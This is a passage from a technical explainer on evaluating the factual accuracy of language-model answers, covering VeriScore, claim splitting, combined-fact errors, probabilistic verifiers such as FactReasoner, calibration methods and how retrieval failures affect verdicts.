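where $P$ is factual precision and $R_K$ stands in for recall. $K$ is the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to that kind of prompt. An answer with no supported claims scores 0, and a model's VeriScore is the mean over its answers. If $K$ is 20, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 75%. One with five claims, all of them supported, scores only 40%, because its $R_K$ is 0.25.

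Answer length therefore has a large effect on the score. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and a later one 43.5, and Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the later version's shorter answers (about 9 sentences instead of 16). They consider it debatable whether a longer answer should always score higher.

To test the extraction step, Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight datasets, including biographies, Wikipedia articles, history questions and short stories. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and chose the list with more checkable and less uncheckable content. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, to save time and money, Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's last step, which removes claims that aren't worth checking. That probably made SAFE look worse on the quality the annotators were judging,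 although they say this step also removes claims that should stay.

A second test gives more convincing evidence that VeriScore is selective. Using GPT-4, it extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from invented stories, 0.92 from answers to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online (the ShareGPT dataset), and 2.08 from biographies. It therefore takes almost no claims from fiction, but these ratios can't show whether it misses checkable claims in factual text. The split also varies with the model that makes it. Checking 400 answers with OpenAI's models cost over $1,000, so the researchers trained a small open model to imitate GPT-4's extraction. Its output matched GPT-4's exactly in only 43.7% of 300 comparisons, although the wording was usually similar.

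Song and colleagues then scored 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on six kinds of prompt, with 50 prompts each. The table shows the scores of four of these models on three of the kinds of prompt. ELI5 is a collection of questions that ask for simple explanations.

| Model | Biographies | ELI5 | ShareGPT | Average of all six tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 71.7 | 51.5 | 66.5 |
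| Claude 3 Opus | 52.7 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 61.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 47.6 | 64.9 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.2) | 30.0 | 58.8 | 54.8 | 51.5 |

GPT-4o came first on five of the tasks. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, scored highest on ShareGPT prompts, although it got only 30.0 on biographies. With 50 prompts, its lead of about three points could easily be chance, but it clearly no longer trailed by almost 27 points, as it had on biographies. Song and colleagues conclude that a model's score on one task need not predict its score on another, and that an evaluation should cover several tasks.

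I'd expect this to matter more for the size of a score than for the ranking of models.

Kendall's τ compares two rankings and equals 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The τ between each task's ranking of models and the ranking by overall average ranged across the six tasks from 0.56 for ShareGPT to 0.83 for biographies. Biographies were a fairly good guide to which models did better overall, but a poor guide to how high they would score on other tasks. For example, GPT-4o scored 56.7 on biographies and 86.7 on LongFact, a set of questions about objects and concepts.

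Outside biographies, claims are also harder to keep short. VeriScore's claims from ELI5 answers averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies. One example of a longer claim is that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Splitting it into one claim about the victory and another about the reputation would make it easier to check, but would lose the connection between them. When annotators checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against search results, they found 55% supported and 3% contradicted. They could not decide the other 42%, often because no source mentioned the claimed connection.

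### Does splitting make the verdicts more accurate?

Splitting a sentence into claims shows which part is wrong. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary saying that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disagreed only about labour. Of the sentence's four claims, the source supports three but not the fourth, that experts disagree about the weather. A verdict of "not supported" on the whole sentence would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the error is about the weather.

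Researchers disagree about whether splitting also makes the verdict on the sentence more accurate. *MiniCheck* tested this on a benchmark built from ten datasets with human labels. Each verifier judged whole sentences, then judged their claims separately and accepted a sentence only if it accepted every claim. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, from 75.3% to 75.6%. For seven smaller verifiers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive, and the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

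The gain from splitting can vanish because the verifier's errors accumulate across claims. Suppose that a verifier accepts true claims at rate $s$ and false ones at rate $u$, with independent errors, and accepts a sentence only if it accepts every claim in it. It accepts a sentence of $k$ true claims with probability $s^k$, and a sentence in which one of the $k$ claims is false with probability $u\,s^{k-1}$. With $s$ = 0.95, $u$ = 0.20 and four claims, it accepts 81% of the fully true sentences and 17% of those with an error, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. A verifier that reads whole sentences would have the same balanced accuracy if it accepted 90% of the true ones and 26% of the false ones. Splitting makes the checker stricter, but it improves accuracy only if the claims are sufficiently easier to judge than the sentence.

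According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025), *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Qisheng Hu, Quanyu Long and Wenya Wang, 2025) found that weak verifiers benefit most from easier claims, as might be expected. The results in *MiniCheck* don't fit this pattern well, since the two verifiers with the lowest accuracy on whole sentences lost the most from splitting.

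Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that studies disagree partly because they pair claims with evidence in different ways. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the passages in news articles that bore on each claim. Qwen3-14B, an open model, then judged whether each rumour was true or false, with unverified rumours excluded. Each score below is the mean of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

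| What the model read | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| The rumour and all its evidence, without a split | 0.564 |
| Claims with their correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Claims with their correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

The largest gain, 0.063, required both separate evidence and the correct verdict on every claim. A real checker wouldn't have those verdicts, and without them separate evidence did slightly worse than no split. Akhter and colleagues treat the 0.063 gain as an upper bound. When they used Qwen's predicted verdicts on a smaller test set, F1 was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence, so separate evidence may limit the damage from wrong verdicts.

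They also tested splitting on two other datasets. It lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and from 0.737 to 0.725 on COVID-Fact, where the difference was not statistically significant. No one had marked evidence for the individual claims, so both tests repeated all the evidence for each claim and supplied no verdicts. The results therefore don't show whether separate evidence would have helped.

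### Fitting the split to the verifier

Lu and colleagues looked for the claim size that suits each verifier. They merged claims from FActScore's data into passages with up to 16 facts and measured each verifier's confidence as the difference between its probabilities for "True" and "False". With retrieved evidence, Llama3-8B was most confident about single facts, while Inst-LLaMA, one of FActScore's own verifiers, was most confident about pairs. A third model was most confident about passages with four facts.

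They then trained a small program to decide whether to split a claim further, and rewarded it when the verifier's confidence rose. For passages of two or four facts from PerplexityAI, accuracy was 0.12 higher on average than with earlier ways of splitting. On ChatGPT's four-fact passages, accuracy was lower. With retrieval, it was 0.65, compared with 0.84 for FActScore's split, even though the verifier was slightly more confident.

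A likely reason is that the program splits text into fewer claims, which makes the checker more lenient. This helps on PerplexityAI's passages, most of which seem to be entirely true, and hurts on ChatGPT's, most of which seem to contain an error. When Magomere and colleagues ran the same method, it produced only 1.7 claims per text on average. It caught only 8% of the long Microsoft Copilot answers that annotators had labelled as not supported.

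Magomere and colleagues trained their own splitter, based on Llama-3.1-8B, using both the verifier's judgements and a checklist of quality requirements. Its F1 averaged 71.8% over six test settings, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's instructions and 65.5% for FActScore's. The checklist seems to help with new kinds of text. When they trained the splitter on only the verifier's judgements and correct formatting, F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on PerplexityAI's biographies but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on general knowledge questions. They compared only ways of splitting, so their results don't show whether any of them beats judging the whole sentence.

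*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems, splits only some sentences. A model lists the pairs of entities that a sentence connects, such as a discoverer and a discovery, and the system treats these pairs as links in a network. If every entity can be reached from every other in three links or fewer, the verifier judges the whole sentence. Otherwise it judges each link. If the evidence doesn't settle a link, the system writes a new claim about that part of the sentence and searches again.

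With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4% on 2,468 sentences that both systems covered. The difference was not significant. When the systems also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from undecided ones, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%. ElementCheck also needed fewer searches, about 21 per answer compared with 34 for VeriScore.

The rule for choosing which sentences to split contributed little to this, since choosing the same number at random lowered balanced accuracy by less than one point. The second search contributed much more. In a version without the rule, it raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5% and the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. Splitting may therefore help more with finding evidence than with judging it. *MiniCheck* is compatible with this, because its verifiers already had the documents,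 and the paper notes that a checker may still need separate claims to search for them.

### True claims can form a false whole

Checking claims one at a time can miss errors in how a text combines them. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football coach. The model merged the two men, giving the swimmer's birth year (1936) and the coach's year of death (1970). Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the biography's FActScore is 100% even though it describes a man who never existed.

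To measure the problem, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one person. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages that a search had found for the name and asked for a biography. Their corrected score, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that fits each group best and checks the whole group against that page alone. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

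| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama-13b-chat scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. It tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, but it more often mixed up facts about people with the same name. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but caught fewer of these mix-ups, and gave Llama-13b-chat 86.4%. The models date from 2023, and the researchers chose the names for their ambiguity, so the score differences don't show how often models make this mistake in ordinary use.

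Changing the order of events can mislead a reader in a similar way. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, whose partner Mike was violent towards her. She left him and later went out with John. If a text puts the outing with John first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event happened.

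Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story that presented the shuffled order as the real one. The test has four levels of difficulty, based on how many pairs of events were reversed. With five events, which form ten pairs, the easiest level would reverse eight or nine pairs and the hardest only one. Annotators checked 200 of the false stories and found that, at each level, at least 96% had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events intact.

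With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50 at telling correct summaries from false stories, which is no better than guessing. The same model reached only 0.64 when it compared the whole text with the source, though newer models may well do better at that. A stronger verifier wouldn't fix FActScore, because two stories that produce the same list of claims get the same score even if they put events in a different order. Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, checks the order of events as well as the individual claims, and it outperformed the other piece-by-piece methods by more than 8%.

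D-FActScore and a check on order may both miss a false "because". Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so splitting them into separate claims removes the only error, the causal link. The splitter by Magomere and colleagues tries to avoid this by identifying causal and temporal relationships before it splits, so that the claims can preserve them. This produces longer claims, like the one about Chuck Norris's reputation, for which a search is less likely to find a source that confirms or refutes the whole claim.

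## How does a verdict become a probability for each claim?

A verifier can mark a claim "supported" whether a passage states it word for word or only suggests it. A reader with time to look up five of thirty accepted claims therefore can't tell from the labels which to check first. Several methods give a confidence score instead, but the scores measure different things, and none is automatically the probability that the claim is true.

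| Number | What it estimates |
| --- | --- |
| The verifier's probability for "True" against "False" | How likely the verifier is to write "True" after this prompt |
| An entailment model's score | How likely it is that a passage entails the claim |
| Agreement over repeated verdicts | How likely another run is to return the same verdict |
| Stated confidence | How likely the verdict is to be right, according to the verifier's own text |

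Getting the probabilities of "True" and "False" takes almost no extra computation, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word anyway. FActScore's small open verifier used these probabilities only to choose a label. If a verifier gives "True" 0.72 and "False" 0.08, with the rest spread over other words, 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90 can serve as its confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) defines certainty as the difference between the two probabilities, which would be 0.64 here. Both numbers are for the same verdict, so at most one can match how often such verdicts are right.

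Their definition also sets certainty to 1 whenever the two most likely words express the same verdict. If the verifier gives "True" a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.32, the certainty is still 1. Some commercial services hide these probabilities, so certainty can't be calculated for every verifier.

An entailment model rates one passage at a time, so a checker with several passages has to combine the scores. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) gives the most weight to the highest score. This is reasonable, since one good passage can be enough to support a claim, but the highest score tends to rise with the number of passages. If each irrelevant passage independently had a 5% chance of getting a high score by mistake, 16 of them would produce at least one high score 56% of the time.

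R2VC also has a language model judge each claim 16 times, with varying sampling settings and random selections of the retrieved passages, and measures how many of the verdicts agree. As with repeated answers, the verdicts can agree because the model makes the same mistake each time.

Getting a verifier to state its confidence only requires a longer prompt. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) prompts the verifier for a label, its reasoning and a confidence, and has the same model re-examine the verdict if the confidence is below a threshold. The paper calls this re-examination calibration, though it doesn't adjust any confidence to match observed accuracy.

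A verifier's stated confidence usually refers to its verdict, so a program has to convert it into a probability that the claim is true. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, keeps the stated confidence $c$ if the verdict is "confirmed", uses $1-c$ if it is "refuted", and assigns 0.5 if it is "uncertain". This conversion doesn't work for FActScore's two labels. A 90% confidence that Wikipedia doesn't support a claim doesn't imply a 10% chance that the claim is true, because Wikipedia may not mention it.

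### The same verdict can mean 95% or 46%

Even a bare verdict implies a probability if we know how often the verifier errs and how common true claims are. Take the verifier from the earlier example, which accepts true claims at rate $s$ = 0.90 and false ones at rate $u$ = 0.20. If a share $p$ of the claims is true, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p+u\,(1-p)}$$

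The denominator is the share of all claims that the verifier accepts. For $p$, we can use ChatGPT's 2023 scores, which were 80% for the most famous people and 16% for the most obscure. For simplicity, we treat "supported by Wikipedia" as "true".

| Share of true claims | Chance that an accepted claim is true | Chance that a rejected claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (most famous people) | 95% | 33% |
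| 16% (most obscure people) | 46% | 2% |

Of 1,000 claims about the obscure people, 160 would be true and 840 false. The verifier would mark 144 of the true claims and 168 of the false ones "supported", so most of the claims with that label would be false. For the famous people, a third of the claims it rejects would be true.

Asking again helps only if the second verdict can fail independently of the first. Each independent acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. Two would raise the probability that an obscure claim is true from 16% to 79%. If the second verdict always repeats the first, the probability stays at 46%, the value after one acceptance.

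The calculation assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same for both groups. I wouldn't rely on that, because an obscure person's page is likely to be shorter, and false claims about that person may be harder to refute.

A verifier's error rate varies with the kind of claim. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) checked values from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and two open models against chemistry databases. Of the molecular formulas their program flagged, 51% were wrong, compared with only 20% of the space groups (the symmetry types of crystals). Part of the reason is that the models made fewer errors on space groups, getting 6% of them wrong compared with 22% of formulas. Flags were even less reliable for band gaps, an electronic property of materials. Of 116 values that a naive check flagged, 107 were correct measurements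 that differed from the database because it held calculated values. A single error rate for the whole verifier would be badly wrong for at least some of these kinds of claim.

### FactReasoner: one probability from several passages

Retrieved passages can also disagree, and a verifier that reads them all at once has to settle any conflict within a single verdict. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) calculates a probability for each claim from the separate relations between claims and passages. After the usual splitting and retrieval, the method has three steps.

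1. Every claim and every passage gets a *prior*, a probability of being true before any comparison. Claims get 0.5. Passages get a high value such as 0.99, or a lower one if the source is less reliable.
2. A relation model, which can be an entailment classifier or a prompted language model, compares passages with claims. It predicts entailment, contradiction or no relation, and gives its prediction a probability $q$. With a language model, $q$ is the probability of the word "entailment" or "contradiction" in its reply.
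3. The program considers every combination of true and false claims and passages. It multiplies the priors by a *factor* for each relation, and these products are the weights of the combinations. The total weight of the combinations in which a claim is true, divided by the weight of all combinations, is the claim's *posterior*, its probability in light of the evidence.

The factors are as follows:

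| Passage | Claim | Factor if the passage entails the claim | Factor if the passage contradicts the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | $q$ | $1-q$ |
| True | False | $1-q$ | $q$ |
| False | True | $q$ | $q$ |
| False | False | $q$ | $q$ |

A false passage doesn't affect the claim's probability, because the factor is the same whether the claim is true or false. Long answers have too many combinations to add up, so FactReasoner uses an approximate algorithm.

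The paper's example is small enough to do by hand. One passage entails a claim with $q$ = 0.8 and another contradicts it with $q$ = 0.9. The weight for a true claim is its prior times one bracket for each passage, and each bracket adds the case where the passage is true to the case where it is false:

$$0.5\,(0.99\times0.8+0.01\times0.8)\,(0.99\times0.1+0.01\times0.9) = 0.5\times0.8\times0.108 = 0.0432$$

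The weight for a false claim is

$$0.5\,(0.99\times0.2+0.01\times0.8)\,(0.99\times0.9+0.01\times0.9) = 0.5\times0.206\times0.9 = 0.0927$$

The posterior is 0.0432/(0.0432 + 0.0927), or 0.32, so the claim is probably false. With only the entailing passage, the posterior would be 0.80. Marinescu and colleagues then add a third passage that contradicts the second and has no direct relation to the claim. This makes the second passage less credible and raises the posterior to 0.59.

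The result depends heavily on the prior of 0.5. With the same two passages, a prior of 0.8 would give a probability of 0.65, and a prior of 0.16 would give 0.08. FactReasoner starts from 0.5 because it makes no assumptions about the answer, but someone checking biographies of obscure people would have good reason to start lower.

The method can also count the same evidence twice when passages repeat each other. If two passages each entail a claim with $q$ = 0.8, the second raises the posterior from 0.80 to 0.94, which is right if they are independent but wrong if one copied the other. The method removes exact duplicates, but a reworded copy would still count twice. Its fullest version records that two passages are equivalent, but by the paper's formulas this hardly changes the result, because the link connects only the truth of the two passages and leaves both entailment factors in place.

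### FactReasoner's labels improved, but mostly through shared evidence

Marinescu and colleagues tested the method on the 157 ChatGPT biographies that annotators had labelled for FActScore. Every method in the table used Llama-3.1-70B and the same Wikipedia passages, up to three per claim. The mean error is the average gap between an answer's estimated and true factual precision.

| Method | Passages considered for each claim | F1 | Mean error |
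| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore's prompt | Its own | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| FActScore's prompt | Its own | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| FactReasoner, simplest version | Its own | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| FactReasoner, with shared passages | Those found for any claim in the answer | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The simplest version calculates probabilities as described above and does no better than FActScore's prompt. The method improves on that prompt only when it also checks each claim against passages that the search found for other claims. This makes sense for biographies, where a passage about someone's career may well mention their birthplace. But the competing prompts didn't include the shared passages, so the test doesn't show that probabilities beat an ordinary verdict on the same evidence. The version that also compares passages with each other scored the same 0.83 and 0.11, because most of the relations it found were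 equivalences.

F1 here seems to measure how well a method finds supported claims, whereas Min and colleagues used it for unsupported ones. If so, accepting every claim would score about 0.77, since about 62% of an average answer's claims are supported. That is higher than the score for FActScore's prompt and not far below 0.83, but the mean error would be very high, at 0.38.

Sharing passages also requires a good relation model. When FactReasoner used a small entailment classifier instead of Llama, sharing passages between claims lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.53 and raised the number of claims marked as contradicted from 5 to 16 per biography. The classifier probably found many contradictions between claims and unrelated passages.

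The extra comparisons require many more model calls. With $n$ claims, up to $k$ passages retrieved for each and $m$ different passages in total, an ordinary verifier needs about $n$ calls. FactReasoner needs about $kn$ in its simplest version, $nm$ if it compares every claim with every passage, and $nm + m^2$ if it also compares the passages with each other. For a biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim, with no passage retrieved twice, the ordinary verifier needs 31 calls and the three versions of FactReasoner need 93, about 2,900 and about 11,500. Claims in a biography often retrieve the same passages, so the real numbers are probably much lower, but they still grow quickly with the length of the answer.

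None of this tests whether the probabilities are calibrated. To compute F1, the program checks only whether each posterior is above 0.5, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. The paper does not report whether claims with a posterior of 0.9 are supported 90% of the time.

It does propose a score that uses the posteriors $P_i$ themselves, an average over the claims that it calls an entropy measure:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -P_i\log P_i$$

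According to the paper, $\mathcal{E}$ is 0 if all claims are certainly true, about 0.15 if all have a posterior of 0.5, and infinite if all are certainly false. The last value is wrong. As $P$ approaches 0, $\log P$ goes to minus infinity, but $P$ shrinks fast enough that their product goes to 0. An answer whose claims are all certainly false therefore gets the same perfect score as one whose claims are all certainly true. With the paper's base-10 logarithms, a claim with a posterior of 0.01 adds 0.020 to the sum, and one with a posterior of 0.95 adds 0.021.

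The measure can still look sensible if few claims have posteriors near 0. This was the case on these biographies, where FactReasoner with Llama marked only about two claims per answer as contradicted. An average of the posteriors would avoid the problem, and if the posteriors are calibrated, it is also the expected share of supported claims.

### Do the numbers match how often claims are correct?

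Several papers from 2026 test calibration directly. Wang and colleagues test a verifier that judges claims from memory to decide which ones need a search. Besides stated confidence and the True/False certainty described above, they measure *consistency*. The verifier writes reasons first assuming the claim is true, then assuming it is false, and an entailment model estimates how much the two sets of reasons contradict each other. For the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model that has learned that Canberra is the capital will write this both times, so its consistency is high.

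Their method, PCC, combines certainty and consistency in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The table gives the ECE of each number with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the verifier. SciFact contains scientific claims written by experts, FELMWk contains claims by language models, and each HoVER claim requires four pieces of evidence.

| | SciFact | FELMWk | HoVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.235 | 0.202 | 0.383 |
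| True/False certainty | 0.275 | 0.264 | 0.428 |
| Consistency | 0.106 | 0.218 | 0.283 |
| PCC | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.302 |

PCC is better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset that the paper reports. Consistency alone has the lowest ECE in nine of the 15 and PCC in five, which contradicts the paper's statement that PCC has the lowest ECE in nearly all settings. The True/False certainty is better calibrated than stated confidence in only eight, so reading a verifier's probabilities is not clearly better than asking it how confident it is.

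Some of these differences are probably noise. The SciFact test sorted 187 claims into 15 groups by confidence, about 12 per group. On so few claims, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.09 if its values were spread evenly over the groups, and somewhat less if they were bunched together, so the gap between 0.129 and 0.106 means little. The gap between 0.235 and 0.129 is more convincing, especially since the difference has the same sign in every other setting.

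A score can be useful for deciding when to search even if it is poorly calibrated. In the full PCC system, the verifier answers from memory only if certainty and consistency are both high. If it is certain but inconsistent, the system turns the most contradictory reasons into a search query, and if both scores are low, it runs a longer search over several rounds. With GPT-4o, PCC reached an F1 of 0.76 on HoVER's false claims, compared with 0.68 for SAFE and 0.66 for FIRE, which uses stated confidence to decide when to search.

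Yang studied a verifier based on GPT-5.4 that could search the web and academic papers, run code, and answer "uncertain" instead of giving a verdict. On 95 claims, it answered "uncertain" six times and was right on 97.8% of the rest. GPT-5.4 with plain web search was right on 97.9% of all 95 claims. Both gave two wrong verdicts, so declining six claims didn't reduce the number of errors.

Plain search also had a better ECE, 0.010 compared with 0.051. That comparison is somewhat unfair because Yang counts every "uncertain" verdict as wrong, regardless of its confidence. If the six uncertain verdicts had an average confidence of 0.5, they alone could add about 0.03 to the ECE. The claims were also easy for this model, which got 96.8% right without tools, so the test has little power to measure the benefit of declining to judge a claim.

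Polat and colleagues compared the confidence that models stated after answering with a *trust score*, the share of an answer's checkable claims that pass the database check. On 958 answers, the trust score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for stated confidence. Stated confidence averaged 0.87, and 83% of the answers were right. ECE can be much larger than this four-point gap because overconfidence in one group of answers doesn't cancel underconfidence in another.

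This is decent evidence that a lookup gives better confidence estimates than asking the model, but the advantage depends on how one asks. When the models stated their confidence together with the answer, their ECE was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the trust score. The two figures come from different subsets of the data, so I'd treat them as roughly equal. The trust score improved more with recalibration.

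### Recalibration with labelled claims

If a verifier's scores are consistently too high or too low, labelled claims can be used to correct them. *Platt scaling* replaces each score $x$ with

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit a set of claims whose correctness is known. Suppose that claims with a score of 0.9 turn out to be correct 75% of the time, and claims with a score of 0.6 only 50% of the time. Then $a$ = 3.66 and $b$ = −2.20 fit both, and the same curve turns a score of 1.0 into 0.81 and a score of 0.3 into 0.25. The claims used for fitting have to be separate from those used for testing, or the result will look better than it is.

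On a held-out half of the chemistry data (484 answers), Platt scaling lowered the trust score's ECE from 0.111 to 0.060. *Isotonic regression*, which can fit any curve that never goes down, lowered it only to 0.088. It works by merging neighboring groups when the higher-scoring one is correct less often. If three equally large groups with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 are correct 40%, 30% and 80% of the time, it assigns 0.35 to the first two and 0.80 to the third. Isotonic regression's flexibility helps if the true curve has an unusual shape, but with few labels it can fit noise.

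Fadeeva and colleagues estimate the two conditional probabilities in their formula with isotonic regression, fitting one curve to claims that are faithful to the retrieved documents and another to claims that are not. A single curve would assume that a given word probability means the same thing whether the model took the claim from a document or from memory.

Recalibration can't separate claims that had the same score, and an increasing curve doesn't change the ranking of the others. Polat and colleagues ran into the first limit when they used the trust score to decide whether a model should revise an answer. On questions about physical constants, the program checked only one claim per answer, so the trust score was always 0 or 1, the same as the verdict, and the calibrated threshold didn't prevent any revisions.

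A fitted curve can also make calibration worse. Abbasli and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the average word probability of answers to trivia questions. The scaling lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.046 to 0.013 but raised that of GPT-4o from 0.090 to 0.232. They don't explain the increase. A plausible reason is that the examples used for fitting differed from the test questions, for instance in how often the model was right.

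The expression $ax+b$ is the logarithm of the odds that a claim is correct, so if only the share of true claims changes, $b$ has to change too. Going from biographies with 80% true claims to biographies with 16% divides the odds by 21 and lowers $b$ by about 3.0. A curve fitted on biographies of famous people and then used on those of obscure people would give 95% to claims that have a 46% probability under Bayes' rule. A small labelled sample of the new text is enough to detect an error of that size, because only about 46 of 100 claims with a confidence of 0.95 would be correct, instead of about 95.

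R2VC recalibrates by fitting a curve to several signals at once, including the word probabilities, the combined entailment score, the agreement among the 16 verdicts and whether the cited passages are the ones that best support the claim. Dixit and Pandey fitted the curve on 10,000 examples from VitaminC, a set of claims based on Wikipedia edits, and tested it on FEVER, another set of Wikipedia-based claims. With an 8-billion-parameter model, recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.031 to 0.013.

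The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong), fell from 0.161 to 0.083. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 84.7%, because R2VC also uses the calibrated confidence to choose among its 16 verdicts. Giving every verdict a confidence equal to the overall accuracy would produce a Brier score of about 0.174 at 77.5% accuracy and 0.130 at 84.7%. The uncalibrated confidence was therefore only slightly better than a constant, while the calibrated confidence was fairly good for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. However, the same model without the rest of the pipeline already had an ECE of 0.014, so the full system mainly added accuracy.

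R2VC also reached 99.8% accuracy on VitaminC itself, but that number is not informative because the model's training data included the whole dataset, even the test examples.

R2VC was well calibrated on average but still made confident errors. Dixit and Pandey examined 250 wrong verdicts by hand and found that retrieval failures were the most common kind and had the highest confidence. In most of these cases, the search had found a page about the wrong person or thing. When the evidence was thin or ambiguous, confidence was usually low. The calibrator could learn from signals such as a weak match between claim and passage, but a passage about a different person with the same name may match the claim very well.

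## How much depends on the evidence that is found?

Even a perfect verifier gives wrong verdicts if it is shown the wrong passages. Suppose it is true that Ilse Brandvold, the invented chemist, taught at the University of Oslo. To accept this claim, a checker needs a source that contains the fact, a search that finds the right page, a passage that includes the right lines, and a verifier that recognises that the passage supports the claim. If these four conditions are met 95%, 90%, 90% and 95% of the time, the checker accepts about 73% of true claims. The table shows how the evidence for this claim could fail.

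| Failure | Example | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source lacks the fact | The encyclopedia omits her Oslo post | The claim looks unsupported |
| The search misses the page | The university's history lists her, but the search covers only her own page | The claim looks unsupported |
| The passage is too short | It breaks off after "In 1950 she moved to Oslo, where she" | The claim looks unsupported |
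| The passage is about someone else | It describes a violinist of the same name who taught only in Bergen | The claim looks false |
| Sources conflict | One obituary has her teaching in Oslo, another in Trondheim | Depends on the checker's rule for conflicts |
| The page is out of date | A directory from 1949 lists her at a paint factory | The claim looks false |

Missing evidence mostly makes a checker too strict, so it rejects true claims. Misleading evidence can also make it accept false ones, such as when a passage about the wrong person supports the claim.

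### Judging with and without passages

FActScore's tests show how much passages can help a verifier. Min and colleagues measured how well two verifiers found unsupported claims, first without any passages and then with five from Wikipedia. The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, for each system's claims.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
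| ChatGPT, with passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA, from memory | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| Inst-LLaMA, with passages | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Rejecting every claim | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |

When checking claims from memory, without retrieved evidence, ChatGPT did worse than the much smaller Inst-LLaMA and worse than a program that rejects every claim. It accepted about 82% of InstructGPT's claims, although annotators found support for only about 43%, so it caught at most about a third of the unsupported ones. Newer verifiers, such as GPT-5.4 in Yang's test, can do much better from memory, at least on easy claims.

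Min and colleagues also sorted 30 of the errors that ChatGPT still made when it was given passages. In 21 of them (70%), the passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In five (17%), other passages distracted ChatGPT, which gave the correct verdict when it saw only the right one. Two claims were unclear without their context, and in one case the annotators had made the mistake. Only one error had none of these explanations; ChatGPT had the right passage and still gave the wrong verdict. With only 30 cases, the true share of errors without direct evidence could be from about 50% to 85%.

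A better search would not necessarily fix those 21 errors. Most of this verifier's mistakes came from accepting unsupported claims, so in the typical case ChatGPT probably accepted a claim that no passage mentioned. If an actor never appeared in a film, the page usually has no sentence saying so. The verifier would have to check the whole page to establish that the film is missing.

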